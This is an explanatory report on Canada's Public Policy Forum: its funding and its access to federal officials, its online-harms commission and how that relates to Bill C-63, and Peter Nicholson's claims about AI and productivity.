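# Canada's Public Policy Forum on AI, Online Harms and Digital Regulation

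## What is the Public Policy Forum, and how does it reach federal policymakers?

The Public Policy Forum (PPF) is a think tank in Ottawa. It is a registered charity with a staff of about 30, and its members are some 200 companies, governments, universities, unions and non-profits. PPF publishes research, but much of its work is bringing officials and executives together. Its work on digital technology includes convening the Canadian Commission on Democratic Expression, a panel that proposed rules for online platforms, and publishing a 2024 report by Peter Nicholson on AI and the economy.

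Many PPF publications are credited to fellows, outside experts or seconded officials who work temporarily under PPF's name, and their views are not necessarily PPF's.

### Origins and leadership

PPF opened in 1987. According to *About PPF*, its founder, Shelly Ehrenworth, believed that business leaders and civil servants too often worked in different worlds, and that this "understanding gap" led to bad policy. PPF was meant to give the two groups a place to talk. Its first board included deputy ministers (the public servants who run government departments), business executives, labour leaders and academics, and early subjects included free trade, tax reform and immigration. Within a decade PPF had 180 members, and its membership has grown only a little since the 1990s.

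*The Postmedia Effect* (2023), a book critical of the newspaper industry and its lobbying, instead names Arthur Kroeger, a career public servant who ran six departments, as the founder. But by the book's own dates, Kroeger retired from government in 1992, five years after PPF opened, so PPF's version is more likely.

Edward Greenspon, a former editor of the *Globe and Mail*, led PPF for nine years. Inez Jabalpurwala took over as president and CEO on January 6, 2025, and Greenspon stayed on as a fellow. Jabalpurwala came from health research and had run the Brain Canada Foundation for almost two decades, during which it raised more than $130 million. In PPF's *Introducing PPF's new CEO, Inez Jabalpurwala*, she listed AI among the subjects her work on brain health had led her to. The board's chair, André Beaulieu, heads the Azrieli Foundation and was a senior vice-president of BCE, the parent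 of Bell Canada, until 2024, according to PPF's *André Beaulieu*. The Azrieli Foundation and Bell are both PPF members.

Serving officials help to govern PPF. PPF's *PPF Board* page listed 17 directors in May 2026, five of whom held senior government posts. Three of these were federal: Christiane Fox, deputy clerk of the Privy Council Office, the prime minister's department; Greg Orencsak, deputy minister of health; and Nadia Theodore, ambassador to the World Trade Organization. The Government of Canada's *Deputy Minister Committee and Memberships* (2025) lists Orencsak as a member and Fox as a vice-chair of the Coordinating Committee of Deputy Ministers, where top officials discuss how to carry out the government's agenda. The rest of PPF's board is more mixed, and includes the economist Jim Stanford and Lisa Raitt, a banker and former Conservative cabinet minister.

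### Members and money

PPF's *Funding* page lists three main sources of income: membership fees, payments for research and convening, and events. PPF also takes donations and has been a registered charity since 2012. The page gives no amounts but refers readers to the returns PPF files with the Canada Revenue Agency.

In December 2026, PPF's *Membership* page listed annual fees of $1,200 for a small non-profit and $20,000 for a company or government body with a budget of $500 million or more (all sums are in Canadian dollars). If all 200 members paid the top rate, fees would bring in $4 million a year. The actual total must be well below that, because universities, unions, associations and non-profits pay at most $4,100.

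The technology companies on a November 2025 copy of PPF's *PPF Members* list were Microsoft Canada, Cisco Systems Canada and DoorDash Technologies Canada. The three big telecommunications companies, Bell, Rogers and TELUS, were also members, as was TECHNATION, a technology trade association. Google, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI were not listed, but they could still have supported PPF through sponsorships or project partnerships, which are separate from membership. Several lobbying firms, such as Earnscliffe Strategies, were also members.

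The same membership list included more than 30 federal departments and agencies and the government of every province and territory except Quebec. Among the federal members were the Privy Council Office, Justice Canada, Canadian Heritage, the broadcasting and telecommunications regulator, and Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, which drafted the federal AI bill. PPF's paying members therefore include both that department and a company that sells AI. A large federal department falls into the $20,000 fee class, so part of PPF's fee income is public money.

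PPF also receives federal grants. The Government of Canada's *Grants and Contributions* database lists $500,000 from Canadian Heritage in August 2017, under a fund for Canadian history. From the same fund, the department committed $325,000 for 2021 to 2024 to a leadership fellowship that PPF runs (Government of Canada, *PPF's Action Canada Fellowship*) and $49,500 for the next three years (Government of Canada, *PPF's Action Canada Fellowship Program*). Another Government of Canada entry lists $100,450 from the Atlantic Canada Opportunities Agency in 2024. PPF's energy project received $30,000 from Natural Resources Canada (Government of Canada, *Public Policy Forum: Energy Futures Forum 2024-25*) and $20,000 from the Canada Energy Regulator (Government of Canada entry, June 2025). These six agreements total about $1.02 million across ten years, and there are others.

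Under some agreements, federal bodies pay PPF partly to bring policy ideas to government. In one for research on Atlantic Canada, the Government of Canada has PPF communicate its findings to policymakers and industry leaders. In a grant from early 2026, the government expects PPF to "amplify their core messages and recommendations" on how to unlock investment in energy, mining and infrastructure projects.

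### Channels to government

PPF has several regular ways to reach federal policymakers. These give it an opportunity to influence them but do not prove that it does.

PPF reaches federal policymakers most visibly through its reports. The best known is *The Shattered Mirror*, a 2017 study of the decline of Canadian news media, which a House of Commons committee cited as a "landmark report" after hearings in 2023. Fellows also write and speak in the press under PPF's name. *PPF Insider* (2023), PPF's July newsletter, collected a month of this work: Shingai Manjengwa in the *Toronto Star* on bias in AI, Peter Loewen in the *Globe and Mail* on digital agents that could replace public servants, and Taylor Owen and Sean Speer on a podcast about the law that made platforms pay for news. On the podcast, Owen warned against a press that relies on government and platforms for half its costs. *The Shattered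 Mirror* had called for public money for journalism, so a fellow's views can differ from those in a PPF report.

Some of PPF's meetings are private. PPF describes its early gatherings as frank conversations "on the record, but not for attribution", so participants could use what they heard without naming the speaker. In a flyer for prospective members, PPF (2022) offered closed-door discussions as a benefit of joining. Other events are open, and senior officials speak at them. The program of PPF's *Canada Growth Summit 2025*, for example, included Sarah Thiele, Manitoba's top public servant.

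PPF has also held an annual awards dinner since 1988, which draws more than 1,500 people. PPF bills it as a reunion of the "who's who" of public policy. A party called Wonk Prom follows the dinner. Prime Minister Justin Trudeau hosted in 2017, and in 2018 PPF honoured Mark Carney, a former central banker who became prime minister in 2025.

PPF also takes public servants on loan. In July 2023 Marian Campbell Jarvis, a senior assistant deputy minister in the immigration department and former assistant secretary to the cabinet, came to PPF through Interchange, a federal arrangement that lends officials to outside organizations. PPF called her its first "PPF-Public Service Senior Fellow" and described the post as a one-year pilot, run with the office that manages the careers of assistant deputy ministers. It hoped to receive such an official every year. An exchange like this gives PPF someone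 who knows how cabinet papers get written, and the official returns to government with PPF's contacts.

Finally, PPF reaches policymakers through its training arm, PPF Academy, which sells courses to officials and others. One of the courses is about AI policy.

### AI Policy Compass

PPF Academy and Mila, a Montreal AI institute with more than 1,000 researchers, announced AI Policy Compass in July 2023. The course is for leaders and policy professionals who work on AI policy in federal, provincial and municipal government. People from companies, universities and non-profits can also enrol, so an official drafting AI rules may take the course with someone whose employer would have to follow those rules. Participants need no programming experience.

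Mila's *AI Policy Compass* page divides the course into four modules. The first covers definitions, how AI differs from other technologies, and the life cycle of an AI system. In the second, experts use case studies to teach AI's opportunities and risks. The third teaches a framework that sorts the main kinds of policy response to AI. According to PPF's *AI Policy Compass* page, participants practise applying this framework to decisions they may face in their own sectors. The fourth covers leadership in a field that changes quickly. The instructors use case studies, short lectures and demonstrations of actual code, and they survey AI laws around the world.

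The course format has changed since the first edition in autumn 2023. That year, two groups each met for three half-days, two in person and one online, at $1,500 per person, according to PPF's *AI Policy Compass* registration page. The first group's program, on Mila's *AI Policy Compass* site, combined policy responses and leadership in one session. By 2024 the course took two consecutive days and cost $1,800. It now costs $2,050 for 12 hours, about 37% more than in 2023 for the same teaching time, and members of PPF or Mila get 15% off. The 2026 sessions included one in English in Ottawa on March 26 and 27, listed in PPF's *AI Policy Compass for Policy Professionals*, and one in French in Montreal on September 1 and 2. Mila also lists the University of Alberta in Edmonton as a location. Neither organizer's course page has attendance figures, so it is hard to tell how many federal officials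 have taken the course.

A second joint course, PPF's *AI Advantage*, teaches public servants to use AI in their own jobs. It ran online for two hours each on October 6 and 8, 2026, and participants were asked to map their daily tasks and find those where generative AI could help.

PPF's *Generative AI Use Policy* requires staff to review anything AI produces before publication and makes them responsible for the result. It also forbids them to compromise confidential information from members and partners. PPF promises to disclose when and how it used generative AI to produce any major published work.

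### Overlapping appointments

PPF and Mila are connected partly through people who have worked with both. Anna Jahn built PPF Academy and then moved to Mila in spring 2022, according to a biographical note, *Anna Jahn*. The two organizations launched their course the following year. Manjengwa, a PPF fellow in 2023, has since become senior director of education and development at Mila.

Jahn also works in the secretariat of AI Insights for Policymakers, a program that Mila runs with CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research. It gives officials free office hours with a group of AI scientists, who will also test draft policies for technical feasibility. CIFAR's *AI Insights for Policymakers* page lists Rachel Wernick, a PPF fellow, and Mark Schaan, the deputy secretary to the cabinet for AI, on the program's six-person advisory committee. Wernick's seat puts her in regular contact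 with one of the most senior federal officials on AI. The committee also has members from universities and the national standards body. It is separate from the group of experts who advise departments, and Wernick is not one of those experts.

### Critics of PPF's closeness to power

*Financial Post* columnist Terence Corcoran attended the 2017 awards dinner and called it Canada's "undrained national policy swamp" in a column that *The Postmedia Effect* quotes. He estimated that the dinner had raised at least $1 million, which he said PPF would spend on reports giving "ideological backing for Trudeau-style economic interventionism". Trudeau was master of ceremonies, which made the charge easy to make. But PPF's longer record fits an organization that stays close to whoever governs better than one that favours the Liberals. Its 2012 dinner honoured six former prime ministers, three Liberals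 and three conservatives.

Two months later, Nuttall (2017) made a more concrete complaint in *Forum on Trade With China, or Propaganda Campaign?*, which examined who had attended the first closed meeting of a PPF project on relations with China. Almost half of the 35 participants had links to the Canada-China Business Council, which promotes trade, or to one of its offshoots. The government sent two deputy ministers and an assistant deputy minister. No one attended from unions worried about jobs or from groups that track human rights abuses. Jan Wong, a journalism professor and former reporter in China, did not object to PPF having a view but thought that "the axe they are grinding should be visible". Greenspon replied that the discussion had been broad, that sceptics had attended, and that later meetings would take up human rights. He could name only one sceptic, though a former border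 agency president who attended confirmed that human rights had come up.

*The Postmedia Effect* makes the most serious case, because it follows PPF's work on one issue from research to lobbying. In 2016 a Commons committee lacked the budget to tour the country for its study of local news, and PPF took on that work. Greenspon said that PPF was acting "in co-operation with the government" and had not been hired by it; the book calls the resulting report, *The Shattered Mirror*, government-funded. The report proposed a journalism fund with $100 million in federal money to start. PPF then brought together about 40 news organizations and unions, and a draft of the newspaper industry's request for $1.375 billion circulated on PPF letterhead. The final version left out PPF's name, although the industry's press release credited PPF with convening the group. The government rejected the request within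 months. The book also notes that the publishers' association had distanced itself from *The Shattered Mirror* when it came out, complaining that the money would not reach existing newsrooms, which is evidence against the idea that PPF wrote the report to order for publishers.

PPF's answer to such charges rests on the variety of its funders. It tries to have more than one partner on every project, discloses the sponsors of each project and event, and promises in *About PPF* to give advice "without fear or favour". These practices offer reasonable protection against dependence on any one funder, but less against an outlook that most funders share, which was Nuttall's point about the China meeting. Disclosing sponsors also does not tell an outsider who spoke behind closed doors.

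### Prorogation

A think tank cannot control Parliament's calendar, however good its access. On January 6, 2025, Jabalpurwala's first day at PPF, Trudeau announced that he would resign and had Parliament prorogued. Prorogation, which the Governor General orders on the prime minister's advice, formally ends a session of Parliament, and any government bills that have not yet passed die. Two of the bills that died were on subjects PPF had worked on: the government's online harms bill and Bill C-27, which contained the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA).

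## What did it propose on online harms, and how much of it reached federal law?

None of the six steps that the Canadian Commission on Democratic Expression proposed in 2021 had become federal law by January 2026. The closest attempt was the Online Harms Act (Bill C-63), which the government introduced in 2024 but which died when Parliament was prorogued. "Online harms" means injury done through content on digital platforms, such as hate, threats, harassment and child abuse material. PPF came to the subject through its work on journalism, where its proposals had more success.

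### From newspapers to platforms

PPF's *The Shattered Mirror* (2017) treated the internet mainly as a threat to the news business. PPF counted 225 weekly and 27 daily newspapers that had closed or merged since 2010, and estimated that Google and Facebook took about 70% of digital advertising revenue in Canada. Its boldest proposal was a 10% tax, which advertisers would withhold from their payments to digital companies that paid no Canadian tax or did too little Canadian reporting. PPF expected the tax to raise $300 million to $400 million a year for a journalism fund. It proposed little more than a research institute to deal with fake news, and warned that measures against falsehood could end up controlling speech.

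Greenspon later wrote that the report helped inspire three federal measures: the Local Journalism Initiative, a tax credit for journalists' wages, and a change that let journalism qualify for charitable giving. He made the claim in his foreword to the Commission's first report, *Harms Reduction* (2021), by Anderson, Caron-Malenfant and colleagues, so it is PPF's account of its own influence.

By 2018 PPF had shifted its focus to the platforms themselves. In *Democracy Divided*, Greenspon and Owen (2018) argued that disinformation and hate spread online because platforms make money by holding people's attention, and emotional falsehoods hold it well. They compared the danger to the financial crisis of a decade earlier, after which regulators made financial firms limit risks to the whole system without judging individual trades.

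Greenspon and Owen's options included independent audits of algorithms, labels on automated accounts, disclosure of who pays for political ads and whom they target, and a special panel on hate, disinformation and free speech. They also wanted platforms to be legally responsible for content, as publishers are. A British parliamentary committee had suggested a separate tier of responsibility for platforms, which they called unnecessary. Three years later, the Commission came much closer to the British position.

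In between, PPF and McGill University ran the Digital Democracy Project, a study of the 2019 federal election that Owen directed. The Rossy, McConnell and Luminate foundations funded it, according to the Media Ecosystem Observatory's *Digital Democracy*. From August to November 2019, the researchers monitored social media, ran national surveys and tracked what a sample of people read online.

The results were mostly reassuring. According to PPF's *Lessons in Resilience*, disinformation did not play a major role in the campaign, and only 10% of respondents used news sources that cater to one party's supporters. Fewer than 2% of tweets contained hateful language, even under negative hashtags. The researchers found no evidence that social media use worsened hostility between partisans. However, people who followed the news closely were both better informed and more misinformed than others, perhaps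 because those with strong beliefs read selectively.

These findings are less alarming than the "tsunami" of harms that the Commission described just over a year later, partly because the two looked at different things. An election study does not measure everyday abuse, and even a small share of tweets can drive a particular candidate or reporter offline. The researchers also had large gaps in their evidence, because platforms limited their access to data and tools for detecting bots were unreliable. These gaps help explain why the Commission emphasized transparency so heavily.

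### The Commission and its assemblies

PPF launched the Commission in 2020 as a three-year project. It took as its model the Cohen Committee, whose 1966 report led to Canada's criminal law on hate speech. The seven original members were:

- Beverley McLachlin, a former chief justice of Canada
- Rick Anderson, a political strategist at Earnscliffe
- Julie Caron-Malenfant, who ran a citizen participation organization in Quebec
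- Adam Dodek, dean of common law at the University of Ottawa
- Amira Elghawaby, a journalist and human rights advocate
- Jameel Jaffer, head of the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University
- Jean La Rose, former head of the Aboriginal Peoples Television Network

The federal government and the McConnell Foundation funded the project. Owen's research centre at McGill ran the research program. Over nine months the members heard from scholars, police, targets of hate, and executives of Facebook and Twitter.

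The commissioners had uneven evidence that the problem was growing. They cited police figures in which cyber-related offences rose from 17,887 in 2015 to 44,136 in 2019, but 21,047 of the 2019 offences were fraud rather than hate or harassment. The testimony about how abuse affects its targets was more persuasive. Mohamad Fakih, a Toronto restaurateur, had won a defamation suit against people who ran a hate campaign against him, but most people could not have afforded the legal costs.

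A citizens' assembly worked alongside the Commission. MASS LBP, the firm that ran it, sent invitations to 12,500 randomly selected households, received 369 positive replies and chose 42 people, with every province and territory represented. They met 18 times and made 33 recommendations, according to PPF's *Processes, People and Public Accountability*. Two more assemblies followed. Across the three assemblies, more than 90 people gave a total of 6,000 hours, according to PPF's *Citizens' Assembly on Democratic Expression*. Only about 3% of the households invited to the first assembly replied positively, so its members probably cared more about the subject than most Canadians do.

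The first assembly and the Commission disagreed about anonymity. The assembly wanted rules to stop people from using it to escape the consequences of hateful or defamatory speech. The commissioners chose to preserve anonymity to protect dissidents, whistleblowers and victims of abuse. They made exceptions for criminal investigations and for serial offenders, whom the regulator could name.

### The six steps

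In *Harms Reduction* the commissioners recommended a package:

1. Parliament would place a duty to act responsibly on social media companies, search engines, large messaging groups and other services that spread users' content.
2. A new regulator, at arm's length from the government, would enforce the duty through a code of conduct and fines.
3. A social media council of platforms, civil society groups and citizens would advise the regulator on the code.
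4. Platforms would publish risk reports, label bots, archive their ads and give the regulator access to their data and algorithms.
5. Someone who objected to a post could have the platform forward a complaint to its author, or could take the dispute to an online tribunal like one in British Columbia.
6. The regulator could order a platform to take content down within 24 hours if it posed a credible and imminent threat to someone's safety.

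The commissioners deliberately made an exception for the last step. They otherwise opposed laws like Germany's, which fine platforms that miss deadlines for removing illegal posts. Such fines give platforms a reason to delete anything doubtful, including lawful speech.

The duty to act responsibly applies to how a service runs, so a platform does not breach it merely because a hateful post appears. For example, a video platform's recommendation system might lead people who watch one clip about a city councillor to dozens more that threaten her. Under the Commission's plan, the platform would describe the risk in a public report and explain its response. It might stop recommending the clips, limit strangers' messages to her and train moderators to recognize the threats. The regulator could then audit the algorithm to check whether the changes worked.

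If some threats still got through, the platform could defend itself by showing that it had taken reasonable care. If it had kept promoting the clips or ignored her requests to remove them, its liability would grow. The commissioners doubted that even fines of tens of millions of dollars would deter the largest companies, and pointed to Britain's proposed maximum of 10% of global turnover.

### What changed in 2022

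Nine commissioners, including Anderson and Chun, wrote the second report, *Final Report 2022*. Anderson, Elghawaby and McLachlin had stayed on from the first group, and Owen, who had advised it, was now a member. The commissioners thought the first report had concentrated on the content users see, and they turned to the data and algorithms that select it.

They kept the duty, the regulator and the council, and made the plan more specific. The public would get basic access to platform data, accredited researchers and journalists would get more, and a small group could study sensitive data under strict safeguards. Every platform would owe the duty, but its detailed obligations would depend on its size, its type and whether minors used it. The regulator would require audits of algorithms and assessments of their effects on human rights. Users would be able to move their data between services.

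The biggest legal change was in the commissioners' position on lawsuits. In 2021 they said the duty should not give victims a new ground to sue. In 2022 they proposed a law that would generally protect platforms from liability for users' posts but could leave them open to suits over what their own algorithms amplified. A company could ask a court to dismiss such a suit by showing it had tried in good faith to meet its duty. This proposal was very different from the publisher-style liability that Owen had supported in 2018.

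### What the government took up

The government published its own plan in July 2021, six months after *Harms Reduction*, and took the opposite approach on the main point. Platforms would have had 24 hours to deal with content that users flagged in five categories, including hate speech and terrorist content. Anderson and colleagues recount that the response to the government's package of internet proposals was largely negative, and that critics feared for free expression and privacy. In 2022 the government appointed an expert panel to rework the plan. Its members included Vivek Krishnamurthy and Owen, both commissioners that year, and Heidi Tworek, who had done research for the Commission.

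Bill C-63 was much closer to the Commission's approach. Its main sections, cited in Owen's *Final Report to the AI Strategy Task Force* (2026), would have required operators to take adequate measures to reduce the risk that users would see harmful content, build in protections for children and publish a digital safety plan.

| Commission proposal | Government plan, 2021 | Bill C-63, 2024 | Where else the idea was circulating |
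|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to act responsibly | Duties centred on finding and removing five kinds of content | Duty to reduce users' exposure to harmful content | Britain's proposed duty of care |
| New regulator with fines | Digital Safety Commission | Digital Safety Commission | Britain, Australia |
| Social media council | Advisory council | Ombudsperson for users, a different kind of body | Tworek's earlier research, some of it for PPF |
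| Risk reports and access to data | Powers to investigate how platforms moderate content | Public safety plans; data for accredited researchers | European Union's Digital Services Act |
| Complaints to authors; online tribunal | Recourse council for disputes over content | No online tribunal | Canadian copyright law; British Columbia's tribunal |
| 24-hour removal of imminent threats | 24-hour deadline for flagged content in all five categories | 24-hour removal of child sexual abuse material and intimate images shared without consent | Germany's takedown law |
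| Special safeguards for minors (added in 2022) | No separate duty | Duty to protect children | Britain's Online Safety Bill |

The evidence that PPF influenced the bill is strongest for the duty. The bill used the Commission's name for it rather than Britain's "duty of care", and the expert panel could plausibly have carried it from the Commission to the bill. But PPF did not invent the mechanism, and *Harms Reduction* itself noted that Britain was advancing a similar duty. The panel also had members with no connection to PPF, and Owen, Krishnamurthy and Tworek would have brought their own research to it even if the Commission had never existed. The evidence for the other rows is even weaker, because several governments were building regulators and opening platform data at the same time.

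*Democracy Divided* called for a non-criminal remedy for hate speech to replace section 13 of the Canadian Human Rights Act, which Parliament repealed in 2013. The commissioners hesitated, worried that the issue would become a "political football". The government nonetheless included such a remedy in a separate bill in June 2021 and again in Bill C-63. PPF is unlikely to have been the source of the idea, because it meant restoring an old law and groups such as B'nai Brith Canada were also asking for it.

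The government had not brought the online harms bill back by January 22, 2026, when Owen was still urging it to do so.

### Free-expression objections

The Canadian Civil Liberties Association told the Commission that there was too little evidence about the extent and impact of online harm. It also feared that platforms legally responsible for harmful posts would censor controversial speech. Article 19, a free-expression group, had argued against Britain's plan, warning about pressure on platforms to remove speech that is "lawful but awful".

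The commissioners accepted the risk and tried to limit it. Their regulator would supervise systems and leave most individual posts alone, and courts could review its decisions. They admitted that evidence on excessive removal was scarce, partly because the data came from the platforms. Companies might also respond to a law by tightening their terms of service, in which case the lost speech would not be counted as removals under the law. This is a weakness in the systemic approach, because a regulator can avoid ruling on any single post and still push a platform to make a whole category of lawful speech harder to find.

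The sharpest criticism came from Jaffer, a member of the Commission. He signed *Harms Reduction* and agreed that Canada needed a new regulatory framework, but attached a statement explaining why he could not fully endorse the duty. The report left the duty's content almost entirely to Parliament and the regulator, and he wanted to know which kinds of speech would trigger it and how officials would weigh free speech against privacy, equality and due process. He also doubted the online tribunal, and thought that requiring large platforms to run better appeals at their own expense might work just as well.

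Jaffer's colleagues replied that they had left the standards vague on purpose, so that the government, the regulator and the council could work them out in a code that would change with the technology. That approach is reasonable for technical rules but less satisfactory for limits on speech, where people need to know in advance what the law covers. The 2022 report gave more detail on the procedures platforms would have to follow but did not settle which speech counted as harmful. Bill C-63 went further towards meeting Jaffer's objection by listing seven kinds of harmful content.

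McLachlin added in *Final Report 2022* that the Charter of Rights and Freedoms protects even hateful expression, so a government that restricts it must prove in court that the limit is reasonable and justified. This protects against a bad law only if someone has the money and patience to challenge it.

### Owen's proposals for AI

Owen wrote his January 2026 report for the federal AI Strategy Task Force, with Helen Hayes of his McGill centre. It gives his views, not PPF's. His main recommendation is to revive the Online Harms Act and extend it to AI systems that the public uses, such as chatbots. He argues that Canada can start this way without a general AI law like AIDA, though it may need one later.

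Under his plan, AI companies would assess and reduce systemic risks before and after releasing a system. The Digital Safety Commission could demand their data, audit their algorithms and impose penalties. Products that children use would need child-impact assessments, strong default privacy settings and, for chatbots, a procedure for users in crisis. Companies would have to keep child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images off their services and update their models accordingly. An ombudsperson would take complaints.

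Much of this carries over from the Commission, including the duty, the audits, researchers' access to data and the special treatment of minors. Extending these rules to AI companies is a bigger change than it looks, because the Commission wrote them for companies that distribute what other people post. If a chatbot encourages a teenager to hurt herself, the company's own product has produced the words, so there is no outside author to receive a complaint. That strengthens the case for holding the company responsible, but compliance may be harder than deleting a post, because the company has to change how the model behaves and then test whether the change works in new conversations.

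Owen's proposals also go beyond harmful content. He would use a revived Consumer Privacy Protection Act, which was part of Bill C-27, to require labels and watermarks on AI-generated material, disclosure about training data, and human review of important automated decisions. Neither this act nor the Online Harms Act ever passed, though he presents both as existing frameworks that the government could use quickly. Parliament would have to take up both again, and reviving the Online Harms Act would reopen the argument over free expression.

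## What does it claim AI will do for Canada's economy?

PPF's main economic claim is that AI will reverse a decades-long slowdown in productivity growth. Nicholson (2024) makes this claim in *Industrial Revolutionary* and is sure that the reversal will happen, but not sure when. By mid-2026, far more Canadian businesses were using AI than two years earlier, but national productivity figures did not yet show a clear gain.

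Peter Nicholson wrote the report as a PPF fellow. He was the founding president of the Council of Canadian Academies and had been a deputy chief of staff in the Prime Minister's Office. The conclusions are his own, although PPF called his case compelling in its press release for the report, *How artificial intelligence can boost Canadian productivity* (2024).

### Why growth slowed

Canada's GDP per person grew about 0.4% a year between 2013 and 2023, from $56,610 to $58,840 (in 2017 dollars). It can grow if a larger share of the population works or if each worker produces more. Nicholson expects little from the first, because women's entry into paid work has levelled off and the population is aging. Growth therefore depends mainly on labour productivity, the value of output per hour worked. In *From Hype to Output*, a C.D. Howe Institute commentary, Wyonch (2026) estimates that Canada's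 productivity grew about 3% a year in the 1960s and 1970s and 1% a year between 2000 and 2019.

Most rich countries have slowed in the same way under very different governments, so Nicholson looks for causes that they share. He gives four:

- Services, now about 80% of GDP, are harder to automate than factories.
- Education levels have stopped rising much.
- Regulations have accumulated.
- Older technologies, such as the electric motor and the internal combustion engine, have little improvement left in them.

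Compounding makes the last problem worse. An economy that produces 100 units and grows by 3% a year has to add 3 units in the first year but 6.3 in the 26th. Each technology contributes less as it matures, so only new ones can keep the growth rate up.

Nicholson thinks AI can do this because it is a general purpose technology, which, like electricity, spreads across the whole economy and prompts many further inventions. That alone doesn't prove his case, because the microchip was a general purpose technology too, and by his own account the boom it caused was over by the early 2000s. His argument depends on his claim that AI, unlike earlier computers, can handle language, images and unpredictable surroundings, and so can reach the service jobs that earlier automation mostly missed.

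### How AI would raise output

Nicholson writes that AI can affect productivity directly in two ways, by assisting workers or by replacing them in some tasks. Suppose ten clerks answer 1,000 customer enquiries a day. If AI drafts their replies and they answer 1,200, output per hour rises by 20%. If AI instead answers half of the enquiries, five clerks can do the rest, and output per hour doubles. In the second case, the country produces more only if the other five clerks find work elsewhere, a condition Nicholson also states.

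Nicholson considers a third effect, on research, the most important. Help with existing tasks raises output once, but faster discovery could raise the growth rate because each year would bring more new ideas. He cites work by the economist Charles Jones and colleagues showing that ideas have become harder to find, with productivity growth per researcher falling steadily while spending on research has risen. AI that reads the whole scientific literature and proposes hypotheses might reverse that. This is the largest gain he promises and the least certain, and he admits that his crystal ball is "especially hazy" here.

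These effects would address three of the four causes he gives for the slowdown. AI would make services more productive, improve education and training, and speed up invention. He does not explain how it would reduce the burden of regulation.

### The forecasts

Nicholson relied mainly on projections by two banks and made no forecast of his own. *Canada needs an AI plan to reap productivity rewards, report claims* (Hemmadi, 2024) noted that Nicholson gave no dates or dollar figures for AI's impact.

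In 2023 Goldman Sachs projected that AI would add almost 1.5 percentage points a year to US productivity growth over ten years. Its estimates ranged from 0.3 to 2.9 points, depending on how difficult the tasks AI could do were and how many jobs it affected. The ten years start only once adoption is widespread, so the forecast has no fixed end date. TD Economics projected in 2024 that faster adoption could raise Canada's GDP by 5% to 8% over ten years, or 0.5 to 0.7 points a year.

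An extra 0.6 points a year compounds to about 6% after ten years, and an extra 1.5 points to about 16%. Relative to Canada's 2023 GDP per person, those gains would be worth about $3,600 and $9,400 a year, respectively.

| Forecast | Country | Extra growth per year | Gain after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs, 2023 | United States | About 1.5 points (0.3 to 2.9) | About 16% (3% to 33%) |
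| TD Economics, 2024 | Canada | 0.5 to 0.7 points | 5% to 8% of GDP |
| OECD, 2025 | Canada | 0.4 to 1.1 points | About 4% to 12% |
| Daron Acemoglu, 2024 | United States | Less than 0.1 points | 0.5% to 0.7% |

The last two forecasts appear in Statistics Canada's *Artificial intelligence adoption and productivity in Canadian firms* (2026). The figure from Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, is about a tenth of TD's. It is not strictly comparable with the others because he measures total factor productivity, which counts capital as well as labour.

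Nicholson quotes Acemoglu's view that few if any transformative changes will come within ten years. He answers that Acemoglu's doubts are mainly about timing, since Acemoglu also thinks generative AI could fundamentally change scientific discovery. This understates the disagreement, because Acemoglu also expects the effects in the first decade to be small. Nicholson also argues that early forecasts tend to miss a technology's largest effects, as people in 1900 failed to foresee what the car would do. But his examples are all technologies that succeeded, so they show that forecasts can be too low without showing that the forecasts for AI are.

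### Jobs

Nicholson is most confident about employment. He writes that history shows "unequivocally" that technology does not reduce the total number of jobs, and that AI will be no different. In the first decade of the 20th century, about a million Canadians, 35% of the workforce, worked in farming. By 2023, 256,000 did, or 1.3%, and farms produced many times more. Manufacturing's share of jobs fell from about 20% in 1975 to 9%, while services grew from 65% to 80%. He also cites a US study that found 60% of workers in 2018 had job titles that did not exist in 1940.

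This is good evidence against the idea that an economy has a fixed amount of work. As goods get cheaper, people spend the savings on other things, and someone has to produce them. Wyonch makes a similar argument and thinks widespread unemployment is unlikely.

But Nicholson's inference conflicts with the rest of his report. He says that AI has "no precedent in the history of technology" because it amplifies and often mimics the human mind. If so, earlier machines are a weaker guide to what it will do to jobs. People who left farms and factories could move into service jobs because machines did those jobs badly, but Nicholson expects AI to have its greatest effect on services. The shift out of farming also took most of a century, so in many families it could happen between generations. His history supports the claim that new jobs will appear, but not that they will appear fast enough or suit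 the people who lost the old ones.

He expects an uneven transition. AI is more likely to assist highly skilled workers and replace less skilled ones, which would widen income gaps. But among workers who use it, beginners seem to gain the most. He would manage the change with retraining, progressive taxes and social programs.

The evidence so far points to some disruption for workers, but not mass unemployment. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, a left-leaning think tank, cites Statistics Canada's *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2025), which found that 89% of firms using AI had not changed their number of employees. Because that figure counts firms rather than workers, job cuts at a few large employers would barely affect it. The Centre also cites Statistics Canada data from early 2026 showing that employment grew about half as fast for workers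 under 30 as for those aged 30 to 49. Wyonch reports that researchers found a 16% relative decline in US employment among early-career workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. Beginners may gain the most from AI once they have a job, but they may also find it harder to get one because employers can use AI for the simple work they used to give beginners.

### Competition

Nicholson is more worried about the cost of building advanced AI. Training Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023 cost almost US$200 million by one estimate, and he warns that few companies can afford that. He names Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta as the dominant firms, even though Microsoft's Canadian arm is a PPF member.

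His remedies are merger review, fair access to cloud services, support for open-source models, rules that let customers move their data, and public money for computing power, for which Ottawa had set aside $2 billion over five years. Wyonch reports that five large US technology companies had capital spending of about US$342 billion in 2025 alone, more than 800 times Ottawa's annual average even before converting the currency. She concludes that Canada is unlikely to match the leading countries' computing capacity whatever it does, and that policy should concentrate on getting businesses to use AI.

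That would give Canadian firms the productivity gains, but much of what they pay for AI would still go abroad. Canada's own AI companies also sell mostly to foreigners. Nicholson notes that only 1% to 2% of the customers of Cohere, the country's best-known developer of language models, were in Canada. The Centre offers some support for his hope of more competition. It thinks makers of generative AI are less protected from rivals than the companies behind many earlier technologies were.

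### Adoption and productivity since 2024

Nicholson wrote that AI's effect on Canadian productivity depends "almost entirely" on how widely and quickly organizations use it. Adoption has grown fast, though surveys measure it differently. Nicholson wrote that 14% of businesses had used generative AI or were about to. Statistics Canada's *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2026) counts businesses that used any kind of AI to produce goods or deliver services in the previous year. Their share rose from 6.1% in 2024 to 12.2% in 2025 and 19.2% in 2026. A survey for the federal Privacy Commissioner, reported by the Western Standard, found that the use of AI in "business operations" rose from 6% to 16% in 2025.

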